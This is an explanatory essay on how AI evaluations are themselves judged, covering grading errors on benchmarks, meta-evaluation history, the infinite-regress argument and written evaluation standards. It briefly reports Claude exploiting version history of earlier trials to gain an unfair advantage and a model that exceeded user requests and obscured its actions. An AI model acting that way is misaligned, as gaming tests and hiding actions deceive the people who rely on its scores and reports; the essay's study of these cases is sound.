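# How the quality of AI evaluations is judged: standards, meta-evaluation and the regress problem

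## Evaluations of AI systems and the evaluation of those evaluations

An evaluation of an AI system is a procedure that runs the system on tasks and draws a conclusion about it from the results. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to decide whether a model is ready for release, and researchers use them to track what AI can do. Many evaluations rest on a benchmark, which is a fixed, reusable set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. An evaluation can be flawed because its tasks are unclear, its scoring is faulty, or its conclusion goes further than the results allow. Meta-evaluation is the evaluation of an evaluation, by any method. The term comes from the study of schools and social programmes in the late 1960s.

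### An invented result

Suppose a developer reports that its new language model solves 80 of 100 programming tasks. Each task, or item, gives the model a short faulty program and a description of what the program should do, and the model has to write a corrected version. A grader then marks that version right or wrong. A grader can be a person or another language model (an LLM judge), but here it is a small program that runs the corrected code on a few inputs and compares the outputs with an answer key, the record of correct answers. For example, a sorting program given 3, 1, 2 passes the check if it returns 1, 2, 3, the answer in the key.

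The developer uses these 100 items to learn about something like programming ability. This is a construct, a property that an evaluation is meant to measure but that no one can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts such properties with a person's height, which one can measure directly. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a score. It therefore applies to an interpretation of the 80, such as "this model can repair our company's software without a human reviewer", and not to the number itself. The same score might be good evidence that one model beats another but poor evidence for dismissing the reviewer.

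Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. A model that scores 80, 79 and 81 on three runs, for example, gives a reliable score. A reliable score can still be wrong. Stufflebeam (1974), in *Meta-Evaluation*, pointed out that a panel of judges may produce findings that are perfectly reproducible but heavily biased. Likewise, if the answer key is wrong for ten items, every rerun will repeat the same ten marking errors.

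### Where the result could be wrong

One way to judge an evaluation is to examine its tasks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, proposes testing whether two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether an answer to a task passes. It cites a flaw found in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer work. If a task requires a script without specifying where to save it, and the grader checks only one location, a system can follow the instructions correctly and still fail. Clear tasks may still be too easy. Burden (2024) observes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50% on the same test, but if the test consists of trivial items, neither is any good.

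Grading errors can be much larger than the differences between models. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which AI systems reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found that the grader had rejected 96.12 because the answer key held 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could have reproduced the expected figure exactly. The score was 95% after engineers fixed these problems and switched to a less constrained scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and takes actions. They do not separate the two effects, so we can't tell how much of the 53-point rise was due to bad grading.

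A score of this kind measures the model and its scaffold together, so it depends on how the model is run. The number of attempts matters too. Suppose the model repairs any given program with a probability of 55% per attempt. If it has two attempts and one success is enough, the expected score is 1 − 0.45², or about 80%. If both attempts have to succeed, it is 0.55², or about 30%. Both figures are accurate for the same model, so "solves 80 of 100" is hard to interpret unless the developer also states how many attempts were allowed and how many had to succeed. Leftovers from earlier runs can also inflate a score. In some internal tests, Anthropic found Claude gaining an unfair advantage by examining the version history of previous trials.

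The precision of a score also depends on sample size. If the developer drew the 100 items at random from a large pool, the standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 72% to 88%. A rival that solves 75 items from a separate draw could easily be the better model. Four times as many items would halve the width of the interval. This calculation assumes a random draw, but most benchmarks don't use one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

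An evaluation's measurements can all be correct and its conclusion still wrong. Burden argues that evaluation is fundamentally prediction, because anyone who declares a system fit for its purpose is predicting how it will perform on tasks it has not yet met. Success with short programs and clear descriptions may be a poor guide to performance on a large, old code base whose users report problems only vaguely. This gap between test tasks and real use is common, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

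*Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies, collected 730 recommendations for good practice, and found that they concerned reporting far more often than how evaluations are carried out. It takes this as a sign that the field sees its failures as failures of disclosure. That may be right, but a count of recommendations measures what people worry about, and the CORE-Bench errors were made in carrying out the evaluation. Fuller reporting would have helped only if someone had then checked the marking.

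### What meta-evaluation is

Michael Scriven, a philosopher who helped to found evaluation as a discipline, coined the term "meta-evaluation". He recalls in *Meta-Evaluation Revisited* (2009) that the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, had asked for his help with several housing projects because it could not compare the evaluations it had commissioned. His first article on meta-evaluation followed in 1969 and discussed a plan for evaluating educational products. According to *The Metaevaluation Imperative* (Stufflebeam, 2001), Scriven applied the term to any evaluation of an evaluation, evaluation system or evaluation device. He worried that inaccurate or biased reports would lead people to buy inferior products and use them on children.

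In 1974 Daniel Stufflebeam, an American specialist in educational evaluation, defined meta-evaluation as a procedure in which the meta-evaluator describes an evaluation and then judges it against a set of ideas about what makes an evaluation good. He called the evaluation being judged the primary evaluation and proposed eleven criteria for judging it. Four are technical, including reliability and whether the findings are true; six concern usefulness, such as whether the findings arrive in time; the last is cost-effectiveness. He conceded that no evaluator can maximise all of them, because the most careful study will usually miss the deadline for the decision. By 2001 Stufflebeam had kept the procedure but changed the criteria to utility, feasibility, propriety and accuracy, along with the evaluator's competence, honesty and respect for the people affected, in line with standards that American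 evaluators had written by then.

Machine-learning researchers often use "meta-evaluation" for particular cases of what Scriven meant by it. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) uses it for checking LLM judges against human preferences. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses it for comparing two systems that write evaluations, on points such as the quality of their code and plans.

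Meta-analysis, which Scriven and Stufflebeam both complain is often confused with meta-evaluation, is a statistical technique for combining the results of several quantitative studies of one question. Pooling five reports on the model's programming scores into one estimate is meta-analysis, while checking whether the grader in a single report marked correctly is meta-evaluation. Scriven notes that a meta-analysis of evaluations should begin with a small meta-evaluation of each study to see whether it is sound enough to include. Otherwise, if all five reports relied on the same broken grader, the pooled estimate would have the same error but a narrower confidence interval.

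### During the work and after it

A formative meta-evaluation advises evaluators while they are still working, whereas a summative one judges the evaluation once it is finished. Stufflebeam thought that insiders should usually do formative meta-evaluation, because they are present when decisions are made, and that outsiders should usually do the summative kind, because readers have little reason to trust a team's verdict on itself. In the programming case, a colleague who tests the items before the run and finds that six of them omit the file name is doing formative work. An outside group that reruns the model after publication and reports that it cannot reproduce the score is doing summative work.

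Formative checks can be very cheap. Stufflebeam charged $100 to review Scriven's plan for evaluating an early childhood programme in California. He judged that the plan would miss whatever happened outside the classroom, such as on the playground. Scriven revised the plan and found the main effects on the playground. A review conducted after the evaluation could not have recovered those observations.

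Checking a system already in use takes more work. In 1995 Stufflebeam and two colleagues examined how Teach for America, an organisation that trains graduates to teach in inner-city schools, assessed its trainees. They read the documents, watched the assessors in training and at work, analysed the ratings for reliability and interviewed participants. They then judged whether the system met, partly met or failed each of 21 published standards. They found the work creditable on the whole, but the assessors' training was too hurried and the evidence about pupils' learning needed strengthening. Under the contract, the reports went to Teach for America to use as it saw fit, so the public got less accountability from the evaluation than its thoroughness might suggest.

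### Complete and partial checks

Scriven lists five components of a complete meta-evaluation. Applied to the programming case, they come to this:

- Data: rerun the model on the 100 items, or go through the logs and confirm what happened on each.
- Values: ask what good programming is for the people who will rely on the score. Passing the tests may be enough for them, or they may also need code that is secure and that a colleague can read.
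- Design: ask whether these items, this grader and this scaffold could have answered the question.
- Analysis: recount the 80, look for items that someone dropped along the way, and work out the interval.
- Conclusions: ask whether the developer's claim about the model follows from all this.

Scriven admits that hardly anyone does all five. He holds that a partial check is still much better than none, and that reviewing only the values and the design, or only the conclusions, can be extremely valuable. He argues that many serious faults lie in the logic of an evaluation, where a trained reader can find them without redoing the work or knowing the local details. The evidence he cites is a volume that he co-edited. He advises starting with the basic assumptions, because a checker who works through a report line by line may correct many small errors and never notice that the evaluators studied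 the wrong question.

The argument is convincing for finding faults. If the developer's conclusion doesn't follow from the score, one reader can establish that in an hour, and good data can't fix it. A clean result from a partial check is much weaker evidence that an evaluation is sound. Someone who had reviewed only the arithmetic behind Claude's 42% on CORE-Bench would have found nothing wrong. A partial meta-evaluation is therefore better than none if the checker states which parts were left out, but it could do harm if readers mistake it for a complete one.

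### Levels of evaluation

In the programming case, the first level is the developer's own evaluation, in which the model attempts 100 items, the grader marks them, and the developer reports a score of 80. The marking belongs to this level even though it is a kind of judging.

At the second level, a checker reads the 20 failed attempts, finds that the grader rejected five correct repairs, and proposes a corrected score of 85. At the third level, somebody examines her check and notices that she read only the failures, so she could not have found any bad repairs that the grader accepted. Suppose the checker then reads 20 of the 80 passes and finds four that satisfy the tests but leave the fault in place. If the other passes are similar, about 16 of the 80 are wrong. The best estimate is then 80 + 5 − 16 = 69, so her first correction, from 80 to 85, moved the score in the wrong direction.

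Third-level work exists in practice. Many researchers check LLM judges against human preferences, and *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* examines whether those preferences are suitable for this purpose. It finds that the labelers' expertise significantly affects the outcome.

Stufflebeam assumed, without argument, that the second level of evaluation is enough in most practical situations. His definition sets no upper limit on the number of levels, which leaves room for the regress argument that each check needs a further check, so no judgement of quality is ever justified.

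Companies now hold back products because of evaluation results. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests in which the model went beyond what users had requested and obscured what it had done, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. Two months later, Anthropic announced a delay because its safeguards against misuse did not yet meet its standard, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Laws, including the European Union's AI Act, also refer to evaluations.

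A mistaken score of 80 can therefore lead a developer to release a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one. Anyone checking the score has three questions to settle. The first is whether the standard for a good evaluation is fixed or changes over time, as Stufflebeam's did between 1974 and 2001. The second is how to check an evaluation when the fault may lie in an item, the grader, the scaffold or the reasoning. The third is when a checker can justifiably stop, given that the checker at the second level had every reason to think she was finished.

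## The infinite regress argument and the replies to it

The checker who raised the model's score from 80 to 85 worked carefully, but someone else had to point out that she had read only the failures. Nobody has yet checked that second person's work. The regress argument generalizes this worry and concludes that nobody ever has good grounds for calling an evaluation sound. Philosophers have discussed the same argument about reasons for beliefs since antiquity, and their replies apply fairly directly to evaluations.

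### The argument and its main premise

Applied to evaluations, the argument runs like this:

1. A verdict on the quality of an evaluation is justified only if it rests on a check.
2. Every check needs a further check.
3. A series of checks must therefore go on for ever, return to a check already in the series, or stop at a check that nobody has checked.
4. An endless series justifies nothing, because there is no point at which the justification enters it.
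5. A circle justifies nothing, because it takes for granted what it is supposed to establish.
6. An unchecked stopping point justifies nothing, because it is a bare assumption.
7. So no verdict on the quality of an evaluation is justified.

The choice between an endless chain, a circle and a bare assumption comes from Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and philosopher of about the second century AD. Scholars call it Agrippa's trilemma, after an earlier sceptic. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) illustrates it with a man who hears from his neighbour that a snake has escaped from the zoo. He asks how the neighbour knows, then how the police know, then how the zoo's director knows, and so on. Sextus concluded that we should suspend judgement, but he saw no harm in acting on appearances and custom. A sceptic of his kind could go on buying whichever model scored higher. This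 is little help to a developer with two conflicting scores for a model that may be dangerous, because custom doesn't settle which score to act on.

On the weak reading of premise 2, any check can itself be checked. On the strong reading, a check gives no support until someone has checked it.

The weak reading is true, and the series it generates is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the natural numbers as a parallel. Every number has a successor, and hardly anyone worries that the series never ends. Similarly, a colleague can reread the log of the 100 programming tasks, and someone else can check the colleague's reading. The possibility of these further checks doesn't remove whatever support the first reading gave. It also doesn't follow that anyone could or should check all the checks together just because someone can check any given one.

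On the strong reading, each check depends on the next one. The encyclopedia compares this to borrowing sugar. Anne gets a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain never ends, Anne has gained a bag of sugar that nobody has lost. Support for an evaluation would likewise have to come from nowhere. A journal article also called *Infinite Regress Arguments* separates two uses of such arguments: refuting a universal claim and showing that a proposed solution never solves its problem. The strong reading gives an argument of the second kind, since every new check has the same need it was supposed to meet.

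The argument therefore works only on the strong reading, though much of its appeal comes from the weak one. The best evidence for the strong reading is that unchecked checks sometimes mislead, as the correction to 85 did, but that shows only that their support is fallible. The later estimate of 69 still included the five good repairs that the checker had found among the failures, and nobody had rechecked those five. If her unchecked judgment had provided no support, the estimate should have left them out.

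A determined sceptic will ask why an evaluator's reading of an item should count for anything at all. This differs from asking whether she read item 14 correctly, which anyone can settle by reading item 14. The philosopher Ricki Bliss, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, makes a similar distinction about existence. An endless series can explain why each of its members exists without explaining why anything exists. Likewise, someone could answer every particular doubt about an evaluation without answering the general doubt about checking. Evaluators mostly face particular doubts, but the regress argument is meant to make the general doubt unavoidable.

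### The problem of the criterion

In his lecture *The Problem of the Criterion* (1973), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a closely related circle. He set two questions side by side: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know something? We seem to need a criterion to pick out the cases of knowledge, but we also seem to need cases of knowledge to find out whether the criterion is any good. For evaluations, the difficulty is that we need a standard to tell good ones from bad ones, and some clear cases of each to tell whether the standard works. (The first makers of thermometers were in a similar position, as they had no trustworthy thermometer to test theirs against.)

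Chisholm called people "methodists" if they start from a criterion and "particularists" if they start from cases. He was a particularist, and he admitted that this position begs the question against the sceptic, though he thought every answer had to.

Particularism is hard to reject when the task is to find faults. Nobody needed a theory of good grading to see that the CORE-Bench grader was wrong to reject a correctly rounded answer, and a standard under which that rejection counted as correct would be a bad standard. Particularism helps much less when competent people disagree about the cases themselves, for instance about whether a test made of short programs provides any useful evidence about performance on large ones.

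### Stopping points, circles and endless chains

Three traditional replies each accept one branch of the trilemma and deny that it is as bad as Sextus thought.

Aristotle accepted that the regress stops somewhere. He held that not all understanding comes from demonstration, and that people who want a reason for everything are asking for a demonstration of the starting point of demonstration. His successors, the foundationalists, hold that some beliefs are justified without help from other beliefs and that these justify the rest. Richard Fumerton, a contemporary foundationalist, argues that the idea of inferred justification depends on this. An inference justifies its conclusion only if its premises are already justified, so any account of inferred justification has to refer to justification again and needs a base case. He compares this to goodness, where things that are good as a means require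 something that is good in itself.

Programming tasks offer plausible base cases. Anyone can see that 1, 2, 3 is the list 3, 1, 2 sorted, so that judgment needs no further check.

An old objection to foundationalism is that any stopping point is arbitrary. If the foundationalist can say why a belief is a good place to stop, she has given a further reason and hasn't stopped there. If she can't, she might as well have stopped somewhere else. Foundationalists usually answer that something other than a further belief can justify the belief, such as simply seeing that a list of three numbers is in order. This seems right for the list, but little of an evaluation is like that. Many inferences lie between "these three numbers are in order" and "this model can repair our software without a human reviewer", and an evaluator can go wrong in any of them even if every base case is secure.

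Coherentists deny that there are such privileged beliefs. Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher, argued in the 1930s that no sentence is beyond revision and that we only compare sentences with other sentences. According to Atkinson and Peijnenburg, coherentists hold that justification applies first to whole systems of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by its place in a system. They don't usually recommend proving A from B and then B from A. In the programming case, the answer key, the logs, the grader's marks and a colleague's reading of a few repairs might each contain errors, but if all four fit together, a coherentist counts that in favour of each.

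Bertrand Russell objected to coherentism in 1906 that a false claim can be part of a perfectly coherent story. His example was Bishop Stubbs, who died in his bed, but one can easily surround the claim that he was hanged for murder with other claims that fit it. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann also showed in 2003 that the more coherent of two systems need not be the more probable one. LLM judges raise the same concern in practice, because two judges that learned from the same text may make the same mistakes. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) considers infinite monitoring chains inevitable when nobody knows the right answers and nobody wants to trust the judges. Agreement is good evidence when the parties would probably have disagreed if one of them had been wrong. Judging whether they would have requires knowing where their verdicts came from,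 which their agreement doesn't show.

Around 2000, Peter Klein accepted the endless chain, which almost nobody had defended before. His view, infinitism, rests on two principles. The first is that no claim may appear among its own reasons, which rules out circular reasoning. The second is that every claim needs a further reason available to the person making it, which rules out stopping at an unsupported claim. Together they require a chain of reasons that never ends or repeats.

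An obvious objection is that people have finite minds. Klein replies that nobody has to go through the whole chain. A reason can be available to a person who has never thought of it, just as the fact that 366 + 71 = 437 is available to anyone who can do the sum. He says that the number of reasons a person must produce depends on the context, and that people stop because they get tired, have to eat, have satisfied whoever was asking, or die.

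Two other objections are harder to meet. Carl Gillett argues that if each claim is justified only because the next one is, adding more claims never brings any justification into the series. R. J. Hankinson, a historian of ancient philosophy, compares such a series to a train with infinitely many carriages, each pulled by the one in front, and no locomotive. Klein replied in a 2003 paper, whose abstract is on PhilArchive, that Gillett's objection isn't a real problem for any regress.

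John Post objects that endless chains of justification are too easy to construct. "The score is sound" follows from "the score is sound and the log is complete", which follows from "the score is sound, the log is complete and the clock was right", and so on without end. The chain contains no circle, because no statement in it follows from an earlier, shorter one. But a chain for "the score is unsound" can be built in the same way. If an endless chain were enough for justification, both claims would be justified.

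Klein can reply that he requires each member of the chain to be a genuine reason for the one before it, which Post's padded sentences hardly seem to be. But then justification depends mostly on how well each claim supports the one before it, and very little on the length of the chain. Klein declined to say what makes one claim a reason for another, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg think his view needs an account of this.

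### Claims that stand until someone has a reason to doubt them

In *On Certainty*, a collection of notes from the last years of his life published in 1969, Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that every test takes for granted something it doesn't test. A chemist doesn't wonder during an experiment whether her apparatus exists. He compared such certainties to hinges, which must stay fixed for the door to turn. Someone who doubts whether the digits on the screen are what they appear to be can't use the screen to test the grader or anything else.

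Michael Williams turned a similar thought into an account of justification in *Problems of Knowledge* (2001). He contrasts two views of entitlement. On the first, which is close to the strong reading of premise 2, nobody is entitled to a claim without first having grounds for it. On the second, which Williams prefers, people are entitled to many claims by default and lose that entitlement when there is a specific reason to think something is wrong, which the challenger has to supply. An evaluator then does not have to answer someone who says only that the grader might be mistaken. But if the challenger points out that the grader compares six decimal places when the task asked for two, the evaluator has to answer the objection or withdraw the score.

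This fits the way competent people argue about evaluations, and it puts the burden of proof in a sensible place. Its weakness is that specific challenges appear only when someone looks for them. The 42% score on CORE-Bench was badly wrong, but nobody had raised a specific challenge to it until a researcher went through the tasks. The owner of a benchmark could even protect its standing by keeping the items and logs secret, so that nobody could find a definite fault. Williams can answer that a person who avoids the evidence is behaving irresponsibly and forfeits the entitlement. That seems fair, but it brings back some duty to check before anyone has complained and leaves unclear how much checking is enough.

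### Methods that work although nobody has certified them

Reliabilists reject the strong reading. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, roughly one that yields mostly true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. On this view, the second-level check has to be reliable, but nobody has to have established that it is.

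Evaluators also care a great deal about whether a method is reliable, and William Alston asked how anyone could establish this. The natural way to test sense perception, for example, is to compile a track record by noting what people seemed to see, looking to check whether it was really there, and counting the successes. But the checking also relies on perception. The argument isn't circular in the usual sense, since "perception is reliable" is not among its premises, but nobody can accept those premises without relying on perception. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), Alston held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion, provided that perception is in fact reliable. He also saw that this was unsatisfying, because a crystal-ball gazer who verifies the ball's pronouncements by consulting the ball will compile an equally impressive record.

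Jonathan Vogel strengthened the point in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) with the example of a driver called Roxanne. She trusts her petrol gauge, which is reliable, but she knows nothing about its reliability. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and also that the gauge was right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable, which philosophers call bootstrapping. It seems that a reliabilist must allow every step, yet she has plainly learned nothing about the gauge.

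An evaluator can do the same with an LLM judge. She has it mark 100 repairs, accepts each mark as correct, finds that all 100 marks match the truth, and reports that the judge is perfectly accurate. Nobody would do this so openly, but the circularity is easier to miss when the supposedly independent labels came from a copy of the same model.

Stewart Cohen generalised the difficulty in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002). If a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable, bootstrapping seems to make it too easy to learn that it is. If we have to know first that the source is reliable, we need another source to establish that, which restarts the regress.

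The usual reply is to give no credit to a test that the thing under test could not have failed. Roxanne's procedure could never have exposed a bad gauge, so it gives her no reason to trust her gauge. The rule is sound, but it doesn't follow from Goldman's definition, because her gauge is reliable and her method therefore produces true beliefs. Reliabilism explains how an unexamined check can be worth having, but explaining how to examine one requires additional principles.

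### A chain of probabilities

Atkinson and Peijnenburg require only that a reason make the claim more probable than it would be if the reason were false, whereas in the traditional argument a reason either passes justification on or doesn't. They then ask what happens as the chain of reasons gets longer.

Suppose a check is sound with probability a when the check above it is sound, and with a lower probability b when the check above it is not. Write P(0) for the probability that the check in use is sound, P(1) for the check one level up, and so on. The check above is either sound or unsound, so

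P(0) = a·P(1) + b·(1 − P(1)) = b + (a − b)·P(1).

If a and b are the same at every level, P(1) depends on P(2) in the same way. Substituting gives

P(0) = b + b(a − b) + (a − b)²·P(2),

and after n − 1 substitutions

P(0) = b·[1 + (a − b) + … + (a − b)ⁿ⁻¹] + (a − b)ⁿ·P(n).

Only the last term involves the check at the top. If a − b is less than 1, that term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − a + b). P(0) therefore tends to b/(1 − a + b), whatever the value of P(n).

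If a = 0.95 and b = 0.2, the limit is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, and the influence of the check n levels up is 0.75ⁿ. The table shows P(0) when the top check is certainly sound and when it is certainly unsound.

| Levels above the check in use | P(0) if the top check is sound | P(0) if the top check is unsound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
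| 10 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations". They illustrate it with a bacterium that usually has a certain trait if her mother had it, and occasionally has it even if her mother did not. The further back an ancestor is, the less her having the trait affects the probability that the bacterium has it.

Adding levels to the chain makes P(0), the probability that the check in use is sound, depend less on whether the top check is sound. It doesn't necessarily raise P(0). If the top check is sound, P(0) falls from 0.95 towards 0.8 as the chain grows.

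The result settles an old dispute. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1929 that if every probability rests on another probability, the original claim has a probability of zero, because each step multiplies it by a number below one. A chain of fifty links at 0.95 each would come to about 0.08. Lewis had left out the chance that a claim is true even though the reason for it is false. Russell made the same mistake in 1948 and conceded it when the philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis still doubted that the corrected series could converge on anything but zero, and he challenged Reichenbach to prove that it could. Reichenbach died in 1953 without having done so, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply the proof.

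There are exceptions. If b is zero, so that no check is ever sound without a sound check above it, then P(0) is aⁿ·P(n). For any a below 1, this goes to zero as the chain grows, as Lewis feared. If a is also 1, P(0) equals P(n) however long the chain is. When a and b vary from level to level, the top check keeps some influence on P(0) only if a approaches 1 and b approaches 0 fast enough. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, half of that influence remains however many levels there are.

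Setting b to zero is the closest this model comes to the strong reading of premise 2. Someone can insist on that value without contradicting the mathematics, but she must then claim that a grader nobody has competently examined is never any good, and experience counts against that.

The model also helps with a problem Michael Bergmann raised for Klein. Bergmann argued that if people stop giving reasons at some point, then either their last belief is unjustified and somehow justifies the others, or they need infinitely many actual beliefs. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that a person may stop at a belief because its influence on the claim she cares about has become too small to matter. She doesn't have to know whether that last belief is true. She can work out P(0) for both extremes, as in the table, and see whether the difference is within a margin she set beforehand.

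This is an impressive answer to the argument that no verdict is ever justified, but it is less reassuring as a guide for evaluators. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.2, it takes eleven levels to bring the difference below 0.05, and nobody checks evaluations that deeply. In practice there are two or three levels, so the quality of the top check still matters a great deal.

The speed of convergence depends on a − b. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give a case where a = 0.95 and b = 0.45, and three intermediate reasons are enough to confine P(0) to between 0.84 and 0.91. With a = 0.99 and b = 0.04, ten intermediate reasons leave it anywhere between 0.35 and 0.91. A large a − b means that the soundness of each check depends heavily on the soundness of the one above, as might happen if the same model did the checking at every level. Adding levels of that kind achieves little, so it is better to have checks with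 a fair chance of being sound even if the one above is not.

### Where the numbers come from

Jeremy Gwiazda objected that calculating a limit is not the same as having reasons, and Adam Podlaskowski and Joshua Smith pressed the objection further. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept the distinction but answer that nobody has to calculate the limit to use the method. A person needs only the reasons she has, the conditional probabilities that link them, and a margin of error.

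The more serious worry concerns the conditional probabilities a and b themselves. Nicholas Rescher objected that a conditional probability is by definition a ratio of two unconditional ones, so nobody can know it without already knowing them. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that one can take conditional probabilities as basic instead, as Rudolf Carnap and Karl Popper did. In their example, researchers find the values by experiment, counting how many daughters of bacteria with the trait also have it. They add that anyone who doubts a value of a or b can treat it as a further claim and support it with its own chain, which turns the single chain into a network.

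A foundationalist may feel that this replaces one unsupported belief with many. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that the new beliefs are of a different kind, because they are only about what to expect if something else is true. They acknowledge that their reply assumes that there is a real world and that observation can support claims about probabilities, and they don't try to refute someone who doubts this.

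For evaluations, the worry arises in practice when somebody estimates a. They have to collect past checks and determine whether each one, and the check above it, was sound. Those determinations are themselves checks, and errors in them matter. If a is 0.90 instead of 0.95, the limit drops from 0.80 to 0.67, a bigger change than the eleventh level could make. Because P(0) rises with both a and b, their lowest and highest values give the range of the limit. If all we know is that a lies between 0.90 and 0.98 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the limit lies between 0.50 and 0.94. An evaluator in that position would learn more from a better estimate of a and b than from another layer of checking.

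The probabilistic treatment removes the need for a final check that is beyond doubt, but it still requires evidence about how often checkers are wrong. That evidence has to come from cases where somebody can tell whether the checker was right.

### What the replies would require in practice

Suppose an evaluator wants to defend the score of 80 out of 100. As a foundationalist, she would identify the judgements on which the score finally rests, such as whether a given list is in order, and make sure that a competent reader could confirm each one directly. She may find no such judgements to support a claim like "this code is readable", and she would have to say so. As a coherentist, she would compare the grader's marks with the logs and with a human reading of some of the repairs. She would then mainly need to show that these sources don't share the same faults.

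On Klein's view, the evaluator should keep the code, the logs and the history of every item, so that there is something to consult when the next person asks why. On Williams's view, she should keep the same records and publish them, because outsiders can't raise a specific challenge without them. She would have to answer each specific challenge, but not the remark that all graders are fallible.

A reliabilist would tell an evaluator to use the grader that works best, even if nobody understands why it works. To claim publicly that it works, she would need to test it on answers she obtained without its help, in a test it could have failed. Otherwise she would repeat the mistake of Roxanne, who judged her fuel gauge accurate by relying on its own readings.

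On Atkinson and Peijnenburg's approach, she would estimate a and b from the record of earlier checks, choose a margin of error, and add levels until the gap between the two extremes fell within it. Scriven would have her stop much sooner, on the grounds that money runs out and that evaluators and meta-evaluators assess each other anyway. If she stopped with two levels above the check in use, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.2, and knew nothing about the check at the top, she would have to report the probability that the check in use was sound as a range from 0.35 to 0.91, rather than as 0.8.

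## Written standards and whether they can be fixed

Anyone who checks an evaluation needs some idea of what a good one looks like, and several organisations have tried to write this down. A written standard saves checkers from inventing their own criteria and lets evaluators know in advance how others will judge their work. Both benefits depend on the standard being fixed, which can mean three things. Checkers might apply the same criteria to every evaluation, whether it concerns a chatbot or a reading programme. The criteria might stay the same from year to year. Or two competent people might reach the same verdict when they apply the criteria to the same evaluation.

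A standard can be fixed in one way without being fixed in others. A committee could apply the same criteria to every evaluation in a given year but rewrite them each January. A rule like "the report must be clear" could stay unchanged for fifty years while readers disagree about which reports satisfy it.

### How the Joint Committee reached agreement

The Joint Committee on Standards for Educational Evaluation, which Stufflebeam chaired for its first 13 years, published its standards for programme evaluations in 1981. In a memorial tribute to Stufflebeam, *Standards of Excellence from a Leader of Excellence*, Patton (2017) recalls that researchers had until then judged evaluations almost entirely on their methods. By the late 1970s, programme staff and funders were openly sceptical about paying for studies they couldn't understand or use. The committee therefore put utility first, followed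 by feasibility, propriety and accuracy, reasoning that a study's technical quality hardly matters if nobody will use it.

Stufflebeam reports that the committee defined a standard as a principle commonly agreed to by the people whose work will be judged against it. Getting that agreement was hard. At the first meeting, Egon Guba told his fellow evaluation specialists that they had a history of letting schools down and had no credibility to set standards alone. The committee grew to 17 members: eight specialists, eight users of evaluations such as teachers and administrators, and Stufflebeam as chair. When the specialists and users first met, a teachers' representative virtually shouted at a psychologist who had worked for a testing company. Donald Campbell, another psychologist, calmed things down by drafting rules, including one that gave every member a veto over any standard. Nobody used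 the veto in the five years the work took.

Stufflebeam thought that the members had learned to value each other's perspectives. They may also have left out anything that would have provoked a veto. They had agreed at the start not to write standards for evaluating teachers, because the teachers' representatives feared that such standards would encourage punitive methods. They took up the subject only after 1981.

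Revised editions of the standards appeared in 1994 and 2010. During the later revision, people argued at length about whether accuracy should come first. Stufflebeam wrote to the committee in 2008 that this would bring back the technically sound but unused reports of the 1960s and 1970s. More than 400 people took part in reviews, trials and hearings, and the order of the standards stayed the same. But the committee added a fifth group, on accountability, under which evaluators should document their work and have it evaluated. A study from 1990 could therefore meet every standard in force at the time and still fall short of one added in 2010.

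The committee wrote its standards for the United States and Canada and warned evaluators elsewhere against adopting them uncritically. Stufflebeam agreed in 2001 that North American standards on matters such as human rights and freedom of information transfer badly to other countries. Patton holds that the overall framework has translated well across cultures, though people have adapted individual standards. Both can be right, because a general standard such as "be accurate" applies across cultures much more easily than a rule about who may see the report, though it settles far fewer disputes.

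### Scoring an evaluation with Stufflebeam's checklist

Stufflebeam's *Program Evaluations Metaevaluation Checklist* (2012) turns the committee's 30 standards into a scoring form for finished evaluations. The checker goes through these steps:

1. Score the evaluation on each standard, using a list of ten checkpoints.
2. Convert the points into a band: 0–2 is Poor, 3–4 Fair, 5–6 Good, 7–8 Very Good and 9–10 Excellent.
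3. Within each of the five groups, count 4 for every Excellent, 3 for every Very Good, 2 for every Good and 1 for every Fair, and add them up. Utility has eight standards, so its maximum is 32, and a total of 30 or more makes the evaluation Excellent on utility.
4. Fail the whole evaluation if it is Poor on any of four standards: responsive and inclusive orientation, justified conclusions and decisions, valid information, or communication and reporting.

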